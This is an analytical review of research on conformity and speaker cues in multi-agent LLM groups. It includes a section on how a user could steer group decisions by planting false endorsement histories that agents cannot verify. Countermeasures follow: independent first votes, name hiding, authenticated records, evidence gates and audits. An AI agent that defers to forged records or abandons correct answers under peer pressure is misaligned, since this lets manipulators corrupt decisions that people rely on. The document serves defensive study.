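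None of these population studies measured the effect of changing only a speaker cue on a group's decision. The formula from De Marzo and colleagues can give a rough estimate of that effect if a cue adds the same amount to every agent's margin throughout the discussion, which has not been tested. A cue that moves the margin by c towards B would then lower the bias towards A by c/(2β).

Suppose, using values invented for illustration, that β = 2 and the group's bias towards A is 0.35. At this β, a group can get stuck on the opinion it is biased against only if the bias is below 0.27, so this group always returns to A. A cue as strong as the change of track record in Qwen3.5-9B (0.56) would lower the bias to 0.21, and an existing majority for B could then persist. The same cue would not overturn a group already agreed on A. That would take a shift of about 2.5, which is larger than any that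 track record produced in the three models Batra and colleagues tested. On this estimate, a moderate cue matters most in a group that is undecided or already leaning the speaker's way.

The effect of a cue on the group's decision may depend on group size. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that agents' tendency to follow the majority weakens as groups grow. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to models misreading narrow majorities in long lists. Its evidence is that the models still recognised a clear majority perfectly. If that explanation is right, a cue might have more influence in a large, closely divided group, where an agent cannot easily tell which side is ahead.

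Researchers could test this with fairly few resources. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* points out that an agent given the same prompt behaves the same way in a measurement as in a population. Researchers could therefore measure how a model votes at every possible tally, once with agent_57 recommending B and once with a stranger recommending it, and use the two curves to predict the group's decision. They could then run twenty real agents on many different questions and record which option won and which votes changed together. If the changes were largely independent, the single-vote results would understate what endorsement can do in a close vote. If the agents nearly always switched together, one agent's behaviour would be a good guide to the whole group's.

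## Whether a user can steer the group, and what prevents it

Bito and colleagues conclude from the agent_57 experiment that "minor contextual modifications by some users" might change how much influence particular speakers have. They add that a few malicious users might be able to manipulate a group's decisions. No such user took part in the experiment, because the researchers wrote every prompt themselves and collected single votes. Getting from those votes to the warning takes six premises:

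1. A speaker cue changes whom a model follows.
2. A user can write text that other agents read as a record of past events.
3. The agents cannot check that record.
4. The cue changes enough votes to change the group's decision.
5. No later step reverses the decision.
6. The people who rely on the group would not want the change.

### How well the premises hold

The best-supported claim is that cues change whom a model follows. Four of six models favoured agent_57 over a stranger, and larger experiments on follower counts, group labels and track records also found shifts. When Soffer and colleagues used one sentence to label seven unanimous but wrong peers as safety-aligned, the conformity rate rose from 13.3% to 19.6%. Labelling them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. The size of the effect is much less certain for peer endorsement than for these other cues.

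Whether a user can write the record depends on the system. In the agent_57 experiment, the record came in the same prompt as the question, with nothing to show who had compiled it. If software compiles the record from its own log of votes and users can't edit it, a user can't steer the group by writing it. This kind of steering is more plausible where agents share notes that any participant can add to, or where a model summarises earlier discussions and repeats what the participants claimed. Bito and colleagues did not examine deployed systems, so their results don't show how common these arrangements are.

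Agents cannot check the record from their context alone. A more capable model might notice a contradiction in a false record, but it would have no contradiction to notice if the record were consistent. Developers can remove this limitation by giving agents a tool that looks up the original log, as long as the agents use it.

Nobody has shown that endorsement can reverse a group's decision. But the earlier voting example suggests that a modest shift can decide a close vote, and that agents that switch together can overturn even a large majority. The average effect over many decisions may understate the danger, because a manipulator has the most reason to interfere when a vote is close.

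Whether a group's mistake can be corrected later depends on what the group is deciding. A faulty program may fail its tests and a purchase may need a manager's signature, but no test can determine whether a room should have contained bananas. Checking the agents' confidence seems unlikely to help much. When Hu and Qu used a model's initial confidence to predict which of its answers would change, the median score was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

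They also rescaled the models' final probabilities, and the preferred answer stayed the same in all 42 combinations of model and dataset. That result was guaranteed, because this kind of rescaling changes a model's confidence without changing the order of its options. For the same reason, recalibrating a model's confidence this way can't restore an answer it has switched away from.

The evidence suggests that a user might be able to steer a group if the system lets users write unmarked records. Confirming this would require a test on a live group, with a participant who has only an ordinary user's permissions. Researchers would compare the group's decisions with and without a false record, and count how many still differed after any normal review.

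### Four objections

The operator, meaning whoever runs the system, usually controls the record. This is a good defence, but controlling how the record is stored doesn't keep false claims out of it. If a participant falsely claims in a meeting that six colleagues backed agent_57 last month, an accurate transcript will include that claim, and an agent reading it later may treat the claim as fact.

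Real discussions also contain reasons, whereas agent_57 only said which fruit it preferred. Reasons had more influence than bare answers in the debates Batra and colleagues studied, so a cue might matter little when reasons are present. But an endorsed speaker can give reasons too. When Tang and Lin attributed identical arguments to an anonymous source and an expert, the expert title still increased the number of changed answers. A cue probably matters most when the arguments on each side are about equally good, which is also when a group is likely to be divided.

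The expert label had a smaller effect in newer models when both sources gave the same argument, so the problem may be disappearing. But the decline was uneven, and an operator can't assume that a recent model is resistant. The finding also concerns titles rather than endorsement, and the newest model that Bito and colleagues tested, gpt-5.1, followed agent_57 more than the stranger.

One objection is that following a respected colleague on a matter of taste is not a mistake. If several colleagues liked agent_57's earlier suggestions, an agent with a mild preference for bananas could reasonably defer to it. Nobody is deceived, and the group may well be happier with the result. But if a user invented the same history, the agent would read the same words and cast the same vote, even though no colleague had endorsed agent_57.

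The conformity rate is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal the harm, which comes from the forged record. This suggests that safeguards should aim to keep records accurate rather than to stop agents from ever deferring. The exception is a vote meant to collect independent judgements. Even a true record can do damage there, because agents that follow the same speaker add votes without adding information.

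### Voting before the discussion

Soffer and colleagues call independent first judgements the most direct remedy. Each agent commits to an answer before it sees anything from its peers, and a program combines the answers before discussion begins. An agent that votes before it sees agent_57's recommendation can't follow it, whatever the history contains.

They recommend this procedure but did not test it. The debates run by Batra and colleagues give some idea of how much accuracy it might lose, since three rounds of discussion improved accuracy by only about a point over the agents' first votes. Those agents were copies of one model answering the same question, and the loss could be much larger if agents hold different information. Suppose one of five agents has read supplier B's contract and found a penalty clause. In a vote before any discussion, the other four would choose without knowing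 about it. The operator could reduce this problem by giving every agent the contract before the first vote, without saying which agent found the clause or what it recommends.

The operator also has to decide what to do if the discussion changes the result. Always counting the later vote lets speaker cues influence the outcome again, but making the first vote final means the group can't benefit from a good argument.

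A compromise is to keep both votes and investigate when they disagree. If a 12–8 majority for supplier A becomes an 11–9 majority for supplier B, three agents have changed sides. The operator could rerun those three votes with the same arguments but without the speakers' names or histories. If the agents return to A, the arguments alone did not persuade them.

### Hiding the names

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested what happens when agents can't tell their own answers from their peers'. In its debates among five copies of one model, each agent saw its own previous answer and one peer's. The standard prompt labelled each answer as the agent's own or its peer's, and the anonymised prompt removed the labels.

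Whenever the two answers differed, the researchers recorded whether the agent next gave the peer's answer ("conformity") or kept its own ("obstinacy"). They model the agent's belief in each option as a count that grows when the agent reads an answer. If the counts are α_own and α_peer before reading, and the agent adds weights w_own and w_peer for the two answers, the gap between conformity and obstinacy is

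Δ = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / S,

where S is the total of all the counts after the update. The first difference reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects how much the labels affect it.

For example, suppose an agent starts with a count of 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's, then adds 1 to its own and 4 to the peer's. The counts are now 4 and 6 out of a total of 10, so Δ is 0.2 and the agent leans towards the peer's answer. If it had added 2.5 to each count instead, Δ would be −0.1 and it would lean towards its own. The labels account for the difference of 0.3, which Choi, Zhu and Li call the *identity bias coefficient*.

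Without labels, Δ should average zero in these debates. When two copies of a model disagree, either answer is equally likely to be the agent's own, so differences in prior belief cancel out. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and type of question | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | +0.608 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, everyday situations | +0.507 | −0.032 |
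| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | +0.236 | +0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | +0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | −0.302 | −0.157 |

The labels moved agents towards their peers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Removing them usually brought the gap close to zero, but for Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions it replaced a lean towards the peer with an equally large lean towards the agent's own answer. Choi, Zhu and Li's claim that anonymisation eliminates identity bias is therefore too strong.

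These findings are also hard to reconcile with those of Batra and colleagues, who found that text gains influence when a prompt labels it as the agent's own. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Batra and colleagues kept the labels and swapped the texts, whereas Choi, Zhu and Li removed the labels, so the surrounding wording may explain some of the disagreement. An operator should therefore test anonymisation with the system's actual prompt.

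For Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, anonymisation reduced the rate at which agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced the rate at which they accepted a peer's correction by only 14.9%. Among copies of one model, a right agent meets a wrong peer about as often as a wrong agent meets a right one. Anonymisation therefore improves accuracy unless, before it was applied, agents accepted corrections more than 4.3 times as often as they gave up right answers (0.643 / 0.149).

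These labels only distinguished an agent's own answer from a peer's. To block peer endorsement, a program would have to remove speakers' names from their messages or replace them with new pseudonyms for each decision. An agent could then read about agent_57's past success without knowing which current recommendation was agent_57's.

Hiding names still leaves the influence that Hu and Qu measured for messages with no speaker. It can even make a message more persuasive, since on average their models resisted a wrong answer from numbered people slightly better than one with no speaker. Anonymity also makes it harder to tell six supporters from one agent repeating itself, so the program should pass on only one message from each agent per round.

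Hiding peers' identities also prevents agents from using track records. Suppose two peers answer a yes-or-no question independently, one of them right 90% of the time and the other 60%. When they disagree, the better peer is right 86% of the time (0.36 / 0.42), but an agent that doesn't know which peer is which can only guess between them.

A program can recover much of this information without showing the agents any names by weighting each vote by ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the voter's measured accuracy. An agent that is right 90% of the time then gets a weight of about 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so the first outweighs five of the second. This works only if the accuracy figures come from similar questions and the agents' errors are fairly independent, which is often not the case when the agents are copies of one model.

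### Authenticated records

Because an agent can't check a credential by reading it, Soffer and colleagues recommend authenticated communication between agents, though they didn't test this either. A program would attach proof of the sender to each message and reject any altered message. The same method could protect a history of votes. Agents would receive a claim that agent_57 won the last two votes only if it matched the log.

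The program needs to remove unverified records, not just label them. In Hu and Qu's experiments, a wrong answer remained influential even when the prompt placed it in a corrupted log or described it as part of an unrelated random string. An agent might similarly keep using an endorsement marked "unverified".

Authentication verifies where a record came from, but not whether it is relevant or whether the supporters judged independently. If one user controls six agents that praise a seventh, the log will accurately record six endorsements. An operator who wants to count support therefore needs to know who controls each agent, which may be harder to determine than who sent a message.

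Detailed records also conflict with secret ballots. To show who supported agent_57, the system must keep a list of named votes. If agents know that the others can read this list, some will conform more, as four of the six models did in the named ballot run by Bito and colleagues. The operator can avoid this by letting a program check individual votes while showing the agents only the total. Even a total might encourage them to follow a popular speaker, so a group that needs independent judgements would do better to hide the total too.

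*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) offers a more natural test of trust earned over time than a written credential does. Its benchmark, KAIROS, gives the model earlier questions along with its own answers and its peers' answers, and varies how often each peer agreed with the model. Agreement can be a misleading basis for trust, because a peer that shares all of the model's mistakes will look perfectly reliable. An authenticated track record should instead compare a speaker's answers with the correct ones wherever these later become known.

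### Reasoning before the answer

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, known as *chain of thought*, reduced most of the effects that Soffer and colleagues measured. The table shows how often models adopted a wrong majority's answer.

| Wrong majority | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
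| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| From the model's own group, with a correct outsider | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| From the other group, with a correct ally from the model's own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |

The gap between how often models followed their own group's majority and the other group's majority fell from 9.1 to 2.5 points. A correct outsider no longer made models more likely to choose the wrong answer. Some bias remained with the meaningless colour labels, where models followed their own group's majority 8.0% of the time and the other group's 4.8%.

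Soffer and colleagues counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so they couldn't observe whether reasoning also made the model reject good corrections. Qu and colleagues tested this and found that reasoning greatly reduced the harm done by unanimous wrong peers, but also made models less likely to accept the right answer from unanimous correct ones. They suggest that the first round of reasoning stays in the conversation and anchors the second answer. This helps if that reasoning was sound, but can reinforce the model's mistake if it wasn't.

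Reasoning also costs money because the model generates more text. Soffer and colleagues warn that operators who limit it to save money may bring back the group bias without noticing. Operators also can't rely on reading the reasoning to detect a speaker's influence, since models often leave out the cue that changed their answer.

### Requiring evidence for a change

Tang and Lin tested a more specific instruction, an "evidence gate", which tells the model to change its answer only if the excerpt supplied with the question supports the change. When the other source gave only an answer, three commercial models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 171 times in total without the gate and 76 times with it.

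The gate helped less when the source gave an argument. With the gate, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 switched to the source's wrong answer fell from 24.7% to 20.2%. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 28.1% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the four newer models showed no clear change. The gate may help less here because an argument lets the model read the excerpt as supporting the wrong answer, so the model can follow the instruction and still make the mistake.

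Unlike general reasoning, the gate did not obviously block useful corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the right answer 61.5% of the time with the gate and 57.7% without it, while GPT-4o-mini accepted it 66.7% of the time in both cases. But Claude was tested on only 26 questions and GPT-4o-mini on only 21, so Claude's improvement amounts to one answer.

An evidence gate also needs documents that can answer the question. Tang and Lin supplied an excerpt intended to settle each question, but a group choosing between suppliers may have incomplete documents, and a group choosing between bananas and apples has no comparable excerpt. The gate could also fail if a user adds misleading material to the documents, a case Tang and Lin leave for future work.

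Qu and colleagues propose a more demanding check, in which the model looks for concrete evidence for and against each peer's answer before revising its own. This would make the model less likely to accept the first argument it reads, but it would take longer, and the model might still invent support for an answer it had already chosen. Where possible, a calculation or a program test is safer because its result doesn't depend on how the model reads the discussion.

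### Personas, reflection and training

In BenchForm, Weng and colleagues tried two prompt changes, strengthening the model's persona and adding a step in which it reflected on its answer. Bito and colleagues describe both changes as possible ways to reduce conformity.

However, a lower conformity rate may only mean that a model changes its answers less often, even when its peers are right. Qu and colleagues found this problem with their own reflection step. When unanimous peers were wrong, it reduced the share of right answers that models abandoned, from 63.9% to 41.2%. But it also reduced the share of mistakes that models corrected when unanimous peers were right, from 52.7% to 33.4%. The models mostly returned to their first answers, whether or not those had been right.

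By these figures, reflection saves 22.7 of every 100 right answers challenged by unanimous wrong peers but loses 19.3 of every 100 corrections offered by unanimous right ones, so it improves accuracy if the first situation is more than about 85% as common as the second (19.3 / 22.7). A group under attack might meet this condition. In an ordinary group of accurate agents, reflection would probably do more harm than good, because a mistaken agent probably faces correct peers more often than a correct agent faces peers who all made the same mistake.

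Training might teach a model to tell good advice from bad, which a general instruction to reflect does not seem to do. The training examples need both reliable and unreliable peers, because otherwise a model could learn to resist unreliable peers by ignoring all peers. KAIROS is a useful test of this skill because Song and colleagues designed it to examine both how models use peer signals and how they resist them. BenchForm's Correct Guidance and Doubt protocols can also test it, since the peers are right in the final round of both.

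It is unclear how far developers already train models for this. Soffer and colleagues note that under the published guidelines from OpenAI and Anthropic, a model should follow instructions only from certain agents and treat the output of other agents as information. The guidelines don't specify how much weight to give that information when another agent disagrees. Soffer and colleagues also suggest that training agents to collaborate could make them favour other AI agents more strongly if the training rewards agreement.

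### Auditing a group before relying on it

To find out how much a speaker contributes to a model's changed answers, Hu and Qu recommend reporting four quantities:

- how often the model changes its answer when asked again with no new opinion;
- how often it does so after reading an answer with no speaker;
- how often it does so after reading the same answer from a labelled speaker;
- the difference between the labelled and speaker-free rates.

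If the number of sources varies, they also recommend comparing a statement repeated several times with statements from the same number of distinct speakers. An audit of peer endorsement also needs to compare the same speaker with and without a history of support. Otherwise, it might attribute the effect of naming a speaker to the endorsement.

These rates don't show whether the changes are useful. Tang and Lin therefore propose an audit card that also records the model's initial accuracy, how often it changes right and wrong answers, and how the label affects accuracy. In their example, GPT-4o-mini faces an expert who argues against its answer. The model corrected 14 of its about 20 mistakes (70%), but it also changed about 62 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy across 244 answers fell by 19.7 points. The card also records the date and the prompt, since a provider may change the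 model and the result may not carry over to a different prompt.

An audit of a single model still doesn't test the voting rule or any later review. An operator could cover both by rerunning a sample of past decisions with the endorsement history removed or assigned to another speaker, then counting how many final decisions change. Running each decision twice with the original history would show how many change by chance. The sample has to be fairly large. If a false history would reverse 2% of decisions, a test of 50 decisions would show no reversals 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and the operator would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
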